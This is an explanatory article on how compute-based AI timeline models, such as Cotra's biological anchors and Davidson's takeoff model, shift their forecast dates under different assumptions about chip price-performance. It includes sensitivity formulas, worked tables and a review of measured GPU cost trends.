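# How Sensitive Compute-Based AI Timeline Models Are to Hardware Progress Assumptions

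## What compute-based timeline models calculate and where hardware enters

Compute-based timeline models forecast when developers will be able to train an AI system that reaches some milestone, such as doing any job a person can do at a computer. Developers train a system by letting it adjust itself over a huge number of examples, and the models assume that the amount of computation used in this process mostly determines how capable the system becomes. The forecast then reduces to two easier questions, how much computation the milestone would take and when somebody could afford that much. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* put the cost of training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world at the time. The forecast date is when this cost, which falls over time, meets the rising amount that AI companies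 can spend.

The cost falls partly because chips do more computation per dollar, and in the first forecasts of this kind that was practically the only reason. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the brain's operations per second with what computers could do, and in 1988 predicted human-level AI for 2010. By 1999 Moravec had moved the date to 2040, according to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Most current work starts from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (Bio Anchors). Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the early forecasts gave dates that were too early because they included the cost of a computer that could run a brain but not the cost of finding the program to run on it. Cotra and later modellers added that cost and other factors, so hardware is now one input among several.

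### The requirement and the factors that meet it

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because the totals are so large, they describe them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Growth of 0.3 OOMs a year means doubling every year. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP.

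The training requirement is the amount of computation a modeller thinks the milestone needs. Since better algorithms let developers do more with each operation, modellers state the requirement in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress since a base year, often 2020. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gives an example in which one FLOP with 2025 algorithms is worth ten with 2020 algorithms. The compute gap is the number of OOMs between today's largest training run and the requirement.

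Nobody knows the requirement, so modellers write it as a very wide probability distribution. Cotra's spans about 22 OOMs. For each future year, the model calculates the probability that the requirement is below the effective compute a developer could afford that year. The median arrival date is the year when this probability reaches 50%.

On the supply side, Davidson writes the effective compute of the largest run as a product:

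effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic progress

Spending is the amount paid for computation in that one run. Price-performance is the amount of computation that an inflation-adjusted dollar of chips buys, measured in FLOP/$, or in FLOP/s per $ for speed alone. Its doubling time, in years, equals the halving time of the price of compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability.

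Spending also includes two other factors, the share of a developer's available chips used for a single run and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, so that run took about 6% of the budget. A developer can raise this share for a while without new chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that labs could keep multiplying training compute by five a year this way for one or two more years, even if investment slowed.

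The factors multiply, so their growth rates add when expressed in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's report, lists a compute price that halves about every 2.5 years, spending that doubles every two years after 2025, and algorithms that double in efficiency every two to three years. These rates equal 0.12, 0.15 and roughly 0.12 OOMs a year, or about 0.4 in total, and hardware contributes a little under a third of that.

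### An identity that has to balance

Anyone can count the physical computation in a training run in two ways, and the answers must agree:

computation = dollars × FLOP per dollar = number of chips × FLOP per chip

Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips for 100 days at a third of peak speed, and each chip costs $30,000 and can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Each chip performs about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, for a total of 2.9 × 10²⁶. The chips cost $3 billion, so price-performance is about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. But the developer still owns the chips afterwards. If they last four years, it is fairer to count only 100 days of that life as the run's cost, about $205 million, which raises price-performance to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The two figures differ almost fifteenfold. Either is fine if the spending figure follows the same convention, but a modeller who takes spending from one source and price-performance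 from another can easily start a forecast with a compute estimate that is wrong by an order of magnitude.

Errors in growth rates go unnoticed in the same way. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 rerun of Davidson's model with newer data, puts growth in physical computation for the largest training runs at four- to fivefold a year. It attributes this to spending that grows about 2.5-fold a year and chips that become 35 to 60% more cost-effective each year. Together these give 3.4- to 4.0-fold growth, slightly less than the total. The gap may be rounding, or it may come from longer runs, a factor that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) lists separately and that Cotra and Davidson ignored. If a model has no term for run length, a modeller who wants to match the total has to assign the gap to another factor. Assigning it to price-performance makes chips seem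 to improve faster than they do.

A forecast can match every past training run and still have the wrong rate of hardware progress, because a different estimate of spending growth can offset the error. The error affects the forecast only after spending reaches a limit beyond which training budgets can grow only as fast as the economy. Suppose two modellers both have physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year, but one attributes 2.5-fold to spending and 1.44-fold to chips, while the other attributes 2-fold to spending and 1.8-fold to chips. Their forecasts match until one of them reaches the spending limit. Once both have reached it, chips supply nearly all the growth in physical computation. If the economy grows 3% a year, physical computation then takes almost six years to grow another tenfold in the first forecast and less than four in the second.

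### Three ways of treating hardware

In the biological anchors family, hardware follows a fixed curve that does not respond to a surge of investment or help from AI during the forecast. Cotra treats the human brain as evidence of how much computation is enough. The central estimate is that the brain performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Cotra assumes that a sufficient model would be about ten times larger. Six "anchors" turn this into training requirements. The lowest is based on the learning a person does from birth to age 32 (a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP, after adjustments) and the highest on all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons evolved (about 10⁴¹). Cotra compares this distribution with the three trends above and limits two of them: price-performance levels off after 6 OOMs of improvement, and spending on a run may not exceed 1% of the largest country's GDP.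 In the post that released the *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that many of the inputs "aren't pinned down well". Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* has the same structure, with price-performance as one of four parts that the user can set, but it bounds the requirement with scaling laws, the measured regularities that link training compute to performance.

Economic takeoff models treat hardware progress as an output. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (FTM) uses a growth equation fitted to past chips, in which each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of price-performance. Future progress then depends on how fast that spending grows. Davidson assumes that the world will "wake up" once AI can readily automate about 6% of economically weighted tasks, and that annual hardware research spending will then grow 17% a year. AI also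 takes over a rising share of the research, which speeds it up further. Because cumulative spending is already large, these changes take time to have an effect. In the model, price-performance doubles about every three years at first, and faster later. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, also converts investment in chips, chip factories and research into effective compute, and effective compute into automated tasks. Testing slower hardware progress in these models requires choosing which factors to change, since the returns to research, the research budget and AI's contribution all affect the result.

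The third family dates from 2025 and 2026 and concentrates on AI that automates AI research. Its main example, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, does not use the brain to estimate the requirement. It instead extrapolates measurements by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. Users enter total compute as an amount for each year, and the model calculates how quickly AI speeds up work on algorithms. Price-performance is not a separate input, so someone who expects chips to improve more slowly must first judge whether developers would buy more chips to make up the difference, then lower the compute amounts throughout. Kokotajlo and colleagues also leave out AI's help with chip design and manufacture, and in most of their simulations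 software accounts for most of the progress.

### Dates for different things

The three families do not forecast the same event.

| Model | Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Transformative AI | AI makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling in about 2.5 years where it now takes 25. In practice, the date is the year when training one such model becomes affordable. |
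| Full Takeoff Model | AGI (artificial general intelligence), as full automation of cognitive work | AI could readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, and there is enough compute to run the copies that would replace the people now doing them. |
| AI Futures model | Automated Coder | AI can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. |
| AI Futures model | Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. |

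An Automated Coder is an early step that comes before full automation of AI research. Davidson's milestone is more demanding than Cotra's transformative AI, and Davidson puts its training requirement one order of magnitude higher. None of these milestones is a forecast of the economy in a given year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the first existence of a capability from its deployment and its effects on society, and cites a survey showing how much wording alone can change an answer. In 2023 the median AI researcher put machines that outperform people at every task at 2047, and the full automation of labour at 2116.

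The label also affects the calculation less than one might expect. Karnofsky took Cotra's dates as a guide to something slightly different, AI that can automate all the human activities that speed up science. In its guide to Bio Anchors, Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors under a somewhat different definition. The date depends on the number of FLOP required, and the definition is only loosely tied to that number. It is therefore safer to compare how many years a hardware assumption shifts each model's date than to compare the dates themselves. Even then, the date can shift further in a model with a wide compute gap than in one with a narrow gap.

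### Changing one input at a time

A sensitivity test measures that movement by changing one input, holding the rest fixed, rerunning the model and recording the change in the median arrival date. Davidson did this for the FTM, moving each parameter in turn from a conservative to an aggressive value.

The median does not capture every effect of a changed assumption. Cotra told Filan that giving all six anchors equal weight hardly changed the median but gave a quite different chance of transformative AI within five or ten years. Holding the other inputs fixed when hardware progress changes is also somewhat unrealistic. A developer with a fixed budget and a deadline can start a training run now, or wait and buy better chips with less time left to use them. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate g, the best run length is 1/g. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* uses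 a growth rate of 0.281 a year and calculates a best length of 42.6 months. Halving the growth rate doubles the best length. Developers whose budgets are growing have other reasons to keep runs short, but in principle slower hardware progress should lead to longer runs, so a test that holds run length fixed will slightly overstate the effect of the slowdown.

The kind of change made to a hardware assumption matters as much as its size. Lengthening the doubling time from 2.5 to 5 years lowers the growth rate by 0.06 OOM a year. The gap reaches 0.6 OOM after a decade and 1.2 after two, so the change delays distant milestones much more than near ones. The usual baseline is the historical trend, a constant growth rate fitted to past chips. The alternative is a roadmap path, a year-by-year forecast based on chips that makers have announced, which may change the rate for only a few years and then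 return to the trend.

Changing the starting level shifts the projection by the same amount in every year. If chips today give half the computation per dollar that the modeller assumed, that shift is 0.3 OOM downward. At Cotra's combined growth rate of 0.4 OOM a year, it delays any milestone by about nine months, whether the milestone was ten or forty years away.

A hardware ceiling, the highest price-performance that chips can ever reach in a model, has no effect until chips get near it. At a 2.5-year doubling time, six OOMs of improvement takes about fifty years, and five takes just over forty. Cutting Cotra's ceiling to five OOMs would therefore not move any milestone in the next four decades, unless chip progress in the model slows gradually as it approaches the ceiling. Once chips reach the ceiling, only economic growth and better algorithms can close the remaining compute gap, and if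 algorithmic progress is also capped, the wait can be very long.

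## Estimating by hand how far a hardware assumption moves the date

Two short formulas are enough to estimate what most hardware assumptions do to a forecast, without running any of the models. Both start from a division. If effective compute grows by a steady number of OOMs a year, the wait for a milestone is

T = G / g

T is the wait in years, G is the compute gap in OOMs, and g is the total growth rate in OOMs per year, summed over spending, price-performance and algorithms.

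The same division accounts for most of the error in Cotra's forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI had about twelve OOMs to cross from 2020. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Cotra assumed (0.56 OOM), that takes almost 22 years. At the 10.7-fold growth in Epoch AI's later figures (1.03 OOM), it takes under 12, so the date moves from about 2042 to about 2032. Cotra's median was later still, around 2050, partly because spending growth in that model slows over time.

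### How much a change in the hardware rate matters

Forecasters usually describe hardware progress with a doubling time, which has to become OOMs a year before it can go into g. One doubling is log₁₀(2) = 0.301 OOM, so

hardware growth = 0.301 / doubling time

Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips since 2023 means that computation per dollar grows by 0.177 OOM, or 50%, a year. Cotra's long-run assumption of 2.5 years gives 0.120 OOM, or 32%, a year.

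Call the hardware rate h. Since h is one of the terms added up in g, a small rise in h raises g by the same amount, and differentiating G/g gives the first formula:

dT/dh = −G / g²

With a gap of 5 OOMs and total growth of 1 OOM a year, an extra 0.01 OOM a year from chips brings the date forward by 0.05 years, or about 18 days. The date's sensitivity is inversely proportional to the square of total growth, so halving total growth makes the date four times as sensitive to the same change in chips.

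Dividing both sides by T, and writing the change in h as a fraction of h, gives the proportional version:

dT/T = −(h/g) × (dh/h)

The fraction h/g is hardware's share of total growth. If hardware supplies 15% of the growth, a 10% cut in its rate of progress lengthens the wait by about 1.5%, however large the compute gap is.

Both versions hold only for small changes. For a larger one, let g′ be total growth after the hardware rate has fallen by d. The delay is then exactly

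G/g′ − G/g = G × d / (g × g′)

### The same change in fast and slow growth

The central scenario of *Takeoff speeds update* puts AI systems of 2024 at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and full automation at about 2 × 10³², a gap of 5.3 OOMs. If we round the gap to 5 OOMs, how much later does full automation arrive when price-performance doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 1.7?

One case uses recent growth rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (0.70 OOM), while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year (0.54 OOM). It also estimates that chips improve by 49% a year. These figures are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. The example assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives about that figure from the falling price of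 running open models, after dividing out the falling price of hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate 3.5-fold by a different method in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

The other case assumes that spending has reached its limit. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), spending in Cotra's model then grows about 3% (0.013 OOM) a year, and algorithmic progress halves the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years. A halving time of 2.5 years is 0.12 OOM a year.

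| OOMs a year, unless stated | Recent growth rates | After the spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.5219 | 0.0128 |
| Algorithms | 0.4771 | 0.1200 |
| Chips, doubling every 1.7 years | 0.1771 | 0.1771 |
| Total growth | 1.1761 | 0.3099 |
| Wait: 5 ÷ total growth | 4.25 years | 16.1 years |
| Chips, doubling every 2.5 years | 0.1204 | 0.1204 |
| Total growth with slower chips | 1.1194 | 0.2532 |
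| Wait: 5 ÷ total growth | 4.47 years | 19.7 years |
| Delay | 0.22 years (2.6 months) | 3.6 years |

The spending figure for recent growth is whatever remains of the 0.70 after subtracting the chips, so that the total matches the observed trend.

Chip progress slows by 0.057 OOM a year in both columns, but the delay is 17 times as long after the spending limit. Total growth is about four times lower there, and the delay is roughly proportional to the inverse square of total growth. Chips supply 15% of the growth at recent rates and 57% after the limit, so cutting their rate by about a third lengthens the wait by 5% in the first case and 22% in the second. When growth is slow, speeding up chip progress also changes the wait noticeably less than slowing it by the same amount. If chips improved by 0.057 OOM a year more than the 1.7-year trend, the wait after the spending limit would shrink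 by only 2.5 years.

At recent rates, the hardware assumption has a small effect compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs. With slower chips and unchanged spending, training compute would grow 4.4-fold a year, still within Epoch AI's 90% interval of four- to sixfold for the existing trend. The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At twofold, the 5 OOMs take 5.0 years and slower chips add 3.6 months. At tenfold, they take 2.9 years and slower chips add little more than one month. So if the gap is short and time is limited, the algorithms estimate is probably the better one to work on.

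### Whether growth will slow that much

Spending has not reached a limit yet. An item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* from November 2026 puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. The argument that this growth will end is mostly arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry. Sustaining fourfold growth would require more than doubling the industry's investment every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI has begun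 to speed up the economy dramatically.

Growth will probably take more than a year to drop from one column of the table to the other, because even flat investment keeps adding chips to the stock for some time. Training runs may stop getting longer before spending levels off. Epoch AI finds that they have lengthened 1.4-fold a year and will reach about nine months, the point at which longer runs stop making economic sense, around 2027. If nothing replaces that source of growth, total growth falls from 1.18 to 1.03 OOM a year, and the slower chips delay the date by 3.4 months instead of 2.6.

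The assumption about algorithms needs more defence, since 0.12 OOM a year is a quarter of the current pace, and Cotra's low figure for algorithms was the main reason the Bio Anchors forecast came out too late. The best argument for it is that algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of research in which the only input is the compute available for experiments. In that model, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute. At today's rates the multiple is 0.48/0.70, or 0.68. After the spending limit, physical compute grows by 0.19 OOM a year (0.013 from spending and 0.177 from chips), so algorithmic efficiency would grow by 0.13 OOM a year, close to the assumed 0.12.

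Some experimental evidence supports this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. These were the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI reports that the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. But no experiment in the study went beyond 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions about real training runs extrapolate from there to 10²³.

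If algorithms do follow compute, the addition in g is no longer quite right, because slower chips slow the algorithms too. With the 0.68 multiple, the delay from slower chips rises from 2.6 to 4.5 months at recent rates, and from 3.6 to 6.7 years after the spending limit. People disagree about whether slower chips would slow algorithms or speed them up. Karnofsky argued that if chips disappoint, developers will put more effort into software, so changing only the hardware numbers is the wrong way to respond to Cotra's report. Barnett, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, agreed that the inputs should not move separately but expected algorithms to slow down, since researchers would have less new hardware on which to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues' results are closer to Barnett's view. When they add human researchers to their model, halving the growth of compute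 still cuts the growth of AI capability by about 45%, compared with 50% without the researchers. Their model assumes that AI researchers do not speed up algorithms without more compute. If they do, hardware would matter much less than any of these figures suggest.

### One-off gains and losses

A wrong starting price for today's chips, or a single jump from a new design, changes the level of price-performance and leaves its growth rate alone. A gain of x OOMs means that developers reach the requirement when the rest of the growth has covered G − x. The time saved is the time that growth would have needed to cover the last x OOMs, which gives the second formula:

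change in date = x / (growth rate at the crossing)

The timing of a hardware gain does not matter as long as it comes before the crossing, the moment when effective compute reaches the requirement. If chips turn out to be twice as good per dollar as a modeller thought (0.301 OOM), a milestone reached at recent growth rates arrives three months sooner. A milestone reached after spending hits its limit arrives almost a year sooner, even if the better chips went on sale twenty years earlier.

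This also gives a quick way to handle temporary slowdowns. Suppose price-performance doubles every 2.5 years for three years and then returns to doubling every 1.7. It ends up 3 × 0.057 = 0.17 OOM behind and stays that far behind. Dividing by the growth rate at the crossing gives a delay of under two months if growth is at recent rates and about six and a half months if spending has reached its limit, compared with 3.6 years for a permanent slowdown. A roadmap of announced chips covers only the next few years, so most of its effect on a forecast comes from temporary changes like this one.

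A permanent slowdown works the same way, except that the loss keeps accumulating. If chips fall short by d OOMs a year, then by the original date T they are behind by d × T, and developers have to make that up at the slower growth rate g′:

delay = d × T / g′

If growth is constant, this is the exact formula from before, with T in place of G/g. It also holds when the growth rate varies, as long as the rate is constant between the old date and the new one.

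### Why late dates move more

A distant milestone has a larger T in that last formula and probably a smaller g′ as well, because by then spending will have stopped racing ahead. The effect is easy to see with growth that continues at recent rates for five years and then drops to the rates after the spending limit:

| Compute gap | Arrival, chips doubling every 1.7 years | Arrival, chips doubling every 2.5 years | Delay |
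|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 1.7 years | 1.8 years | 1 month |
| 5 OOMs | 4.3 years | 4.5 years | 2.6 months |
| 8 OOMs | 11.8 years | 14.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 12 OOMs | 24.7 years | 30.3 years | 5.5 years |

At recent growth rates, five years adds a little under 6 OOMs. Milestones closer than that arrive while spending is still growing quickly, so the hardware assumption hardly changes their dates. A gap of 8 OOMs is 60% larger than a gap of 5, but slower hardware progress delays it twelve times as long. The table also doesn't account for any ceiling on price-performance.

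Whitfill and colleagues find the same pattern when they slow the growth of spending instead of chip progress. They take OpenAI's projection of its compute budget, in which growth slows from about 2028, and calculate when AI will be able to complete coding tasks of a given length. In this projection, AI can complete tasks that take a person a week two years later than on the old trend. It can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability the delay is seven years.

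Most models use a probability distribution for the gap rather than a single value. If a model treats the growth rates as known, its median date is the date when effective compute reaches the median requirement. Slower chips therefore delay the median by exactly as much as they would delay a single milestone at that distance, however wide the distribution is. On the path above, the median date moves by 2.6 months both for a modeller who is certain the gap is 5 OOMs and for one who thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 OOMs. But the year by which the second modeller gives a 75% chance of reaching the milestone moves by 2.3 years.

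In practice a wide distribution usually does have a distant median, because it has to cover very large requirements, such as Cotra's estimate of all the computation in evolution. Also, each time a training run passes one of the low requirements without producing transformative AI, the remaining probability shifts towards the higher ones. If a modeller spreads probability evenly over gaps from 2 to 14 OOMs, the median gap is 8, and slower chips delay the median date by 2.6 years. But the chance of reaching the milestone in the next five years only falls from 32% to 30%. Hadshar similarly argues that in Cotra's model, even much more pessimistic inputs for chips and spending remain consistent with very short timelines if the training requirement is low.

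## Measuring the historical price-performance trend

The examples so far used price-performance doubling times of 1.7 and 2.5 years. Both come from measurements of past chips, but other careful measurements range from about one year to almost five. Most of the spread comes from the choice of chips, years, number format and prices, and a modeller can estimate how much each choice matters.

### Fitting a line to past chips

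The usual method starts with a list of chips, each with a release date, a peak speed from its data sheet and a price. Speed divided by price gives the chip's price-performance, P. If progress is steady in percentage terms, the logarithm of P rises in a straight line, so the analyst looks for the line that best fits the points:

ln P = a + b × t

Here t is the date in years. The slope b converts directly into the units that timeline models use:

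- yearly growth = eᵇ − 1
- doubling time = 0.693 / b
- OOMs a year = 0.434 × b

A slope of 0.40 therefore corresponds to the 1.7-year doubling time in the earlier examples.

In 2022, Epoch AI fitted this line to 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI training, released from 2006 to 2021. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, almost exactly the pace Cotra had assumed. The result depended on which GPUs were included. The doubling time was 2.95 years for the 57 GPUs that offered the most computation per dollar in any given month, and 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known machine learning models. Epoch AI recommended 2.5 years, partly because it suspected that the 2.07-year figure also reflected machine learning labs moving towards better GPUs over time. That gain stops once a lab already buys the best chips on sale.

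The measured trend also depends on the years chosen. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimates that computation per dollar grew tenfold about every 7.7 years from the 1940s onwards, which is a doubling every 2.3 years. At the rate of about 2011 to 2017, the cheapest hardware would take 10 to 16 years to make the same tenfold gain. For earlier decades, the economist William Nordhaus found growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year in the two decades after 1980.

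### What shorter number formats add

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers that take up 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits of memory. Shorter numbers are less precise, but halving the length roughly doubles the speed. AI developers found that their models tolerate low precision, so chip makers sped up arithmetic in short formats and added tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying matrices. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that, on the same chips, tensor cores were on average about 8 times as fast in 16 bits as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 13 times as fast in 8 bits. Epoch AI equated the gains from the various short formats with three to nine years of ordinary progress.

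Trends in 32-bit speed miss most of the gains from lower-precision arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured the difference for Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. They covered 102 of its data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 but found prices for only about two-thirds. Computation per dollar grew 31% a year in 32-bit arithmetic and 41% in 16-bit, a gap that compounds to a factor of about 3.5 over 18 years. Chips older than 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so both series use their 32-bit speed. Sparsity, a feature that skips zeros in the data, raises the rates to 40% and 50%, but only some workloads can use it. Adjusting for inflation would add three or four percentage points to each of these four rates.

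Comparisons between single chips can hide a change in number format. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's 2022 H100 costs six times as much as its 2016 P100 but does 17 times as much computation per dollar. That is growth of 60% a year. But this compares the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed. If both chips use 16 bits, the gain is about 8.7-fold, or 43% a year.

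Developers did benefit from these gains, so a model that has to reproduce past training runs should include them. Extending them into the future is much harder to defend. Epoch AI notes that the common number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further, and Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their own trends will continue at the same pace. It is therefore safer to forecast with a rate that holds precision fixed.

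### Weighting chips by sales

In an ordinary regression every chip model counts once, so a card that few AI developers bought has as much influence as the H100. Epoch AI now avoids this by measuring what the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, across 24 chips. For quarter Q,

performance per dollar (Q) = Σ (speedᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

where i runs over the chips sold in that quarter. Speed here is total processing performance, a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision therefore gains nothing. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars.

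The fitted line gives growth of 49% a year, the rate used in the earlier examples, with a 90% interval for the doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Drawing a straight line from the first quarter to the last instead gives only 40% a year.

Growth was uneven over those three years. From early 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance rose about 6% a year, because buyers spent most of their money on the same chips, the H100 and the closely related H200. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, began shipping in volume in late 2024. Its two main versions, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024, 47% in the first quarter of 2025 and 79% by the end of 2025. During that shift, average price-performance roughly doubled each year. In the final quarter of 2025 it rose only about 2.5%, since most buyers had already switched.

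Because the series moves in steps, the start and end dates can determine the estimated growth rate. Refitting the line to Epoch AI's published quarterly figures gives growth of 19% a year, a doubling every 4.0 years, if the data stop at the end of 2024. If the data start in 2024 and run to the end of 2025, growth is 83% a year, a doubling every 1.1 years. Both results fall well outside Epoch AI's interval. That interval comes from resampling the same twelve quarters, so it reflects the scatter around the line but gives little information about how often such steps occur, and the series contains only one full step.

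Price-performance improved more slowly over the longer span from the A100 to the GB200, which covers two changes of generation. At the prices Epoch AI uses, the H100 offered only about 27% more performance per dollar than its predecessor, the A100, which came out in 2020. The GB200 then offered 2.15 times as much as the H100 did at its 2023 price. The combined gain is 2.7-fold in about four and a half years, a doubling every 3.1 years. This probably understates progress somewhat, since the A100 price is what buyers paid in 2022 and 2023, after it had been on sale for some time.

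The GB300's 4-bit speed is about 3.1 times its 8-bit speed, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, whereas the usual ratio is two. Epoch AI's index seems to include this extra 4-bit speed. The GB300 scores a third higher per dollar than the GB200 and costs roughly 15% more, so its speed in the index must be about 50% higher, which is about the size of the extra 4-bit gain. Developers who train in 8 or 16 bits don't benefit from that gain. Dividing the GB300's score by 1.55 to remove it and refitting the trend line lowers growth from 49% to 40% a year, a doubling every 2.1 years.

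### Whose price, and the price of what

Nvidia rarely publishes official prices for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected release prices from databases and news sites, while Epoch AI estimates what buyers actually paid. For the H100 and H200, it can use a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company sold four million of them for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI assumes a price of $30,000 in 2023, falling to $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, that fall alone gives the same chip 25% more performance per dollar over that period. A series built on release prices leaves out such discounts.

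Google's and Amazon's in-house chips look far better value than Nvidia's. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.9 on Epoch AI's index and Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.4, against 2.3 for Nvidia's GB300. Much of the difference comes from which companies' profits the prices include. Epoch AI prices the TPU v6e at around $4,100, which is what Google pays Broadcom, the company that handles its production. The chip costs about $1,600 to $1,900 to make, so that price includes Broadcom's profit but not Google's. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses the selling price, which also includes Nvidia's profit. If Google sold the TPU v6e at a 60% gross margin, about what Broadcom earns on it, the price would be a little over $10,000 and the chip's advantage over the GB300 would disappear.

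This has raised the level of the series more than its growth. A refit using only the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately gives 48% a year, almost the same as for all chips. The two rates could diverge. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. As TPUs take a larger share of spending, the average for all chips will rise even if no chip improves. Google gets that extra computation for its money, but a developer who rents TPUs also pays Google's cloud margin.

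Chip prices also leave out most of what a working cluster needs. One cost breakdown puts a complete server of eight H100s at about 38% more than the chips alone. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that purchase prices also exclude electricity, cooling and infrastructure. If these costs stay in proportion to chip spending, they lower price-performance without changing its growth rate. A 38% markup is 0.14 OOM, so by the one-off formula above, ignoring it moves a date by less than two months at recent growth rates and by about five months after the spending limit. Power seems to fit this pattern, since Epoch AI finds that watts per dollar of chips have stayed roughly flat.

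Estimates for whole systems show slower improvement than the chip-only series. Rahman (2024) gives the rate in its title, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. To price chips with their servers, Epoch AI divides the cost of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compares the leading AI clusters from 2019 to early 2025. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year and hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, so each dollar bought about 1.3 times as much performance each year. Neither estimate shows that server and networking costs are offsetting the gains from better chips, because both data sets end before Blackwell made up most purchases.

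These figures are all based on peak speed. Training runs typically reach 20% to 70% of it, partly because memory is slow. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory bandwidth per dollar grew only about 8% a year, so usable computation per dollar may have grown more slowly than the peak figures suggest.

### A low, a central and a high rate

The table puts the estimates side by side. The intervals in brackets are 95% for Epoch AI's 2022 study and 90% for the others.

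| Source | What it covers | Doubling time, years | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Computers since the 1940s | 2.3 | 0.13 |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest hardware, about 2011–2017, 32-bit | 3.0–4.8 | 0.06–0.10 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021, 32-bit | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 0.122 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best GPUs per dollar each month | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 0.102 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | GPUs used in machine learning | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 0.146 |
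| Epoch AI, 2022 | 91 GPUs, 16-bit | 2.3 (1.7–3.6) | 0.131 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine learning chips, 32-bit | 2.1 (1.6–2.9) | 0.14 |
| Rahman | Leading data-centre chips | 2.6 | 0.11 |
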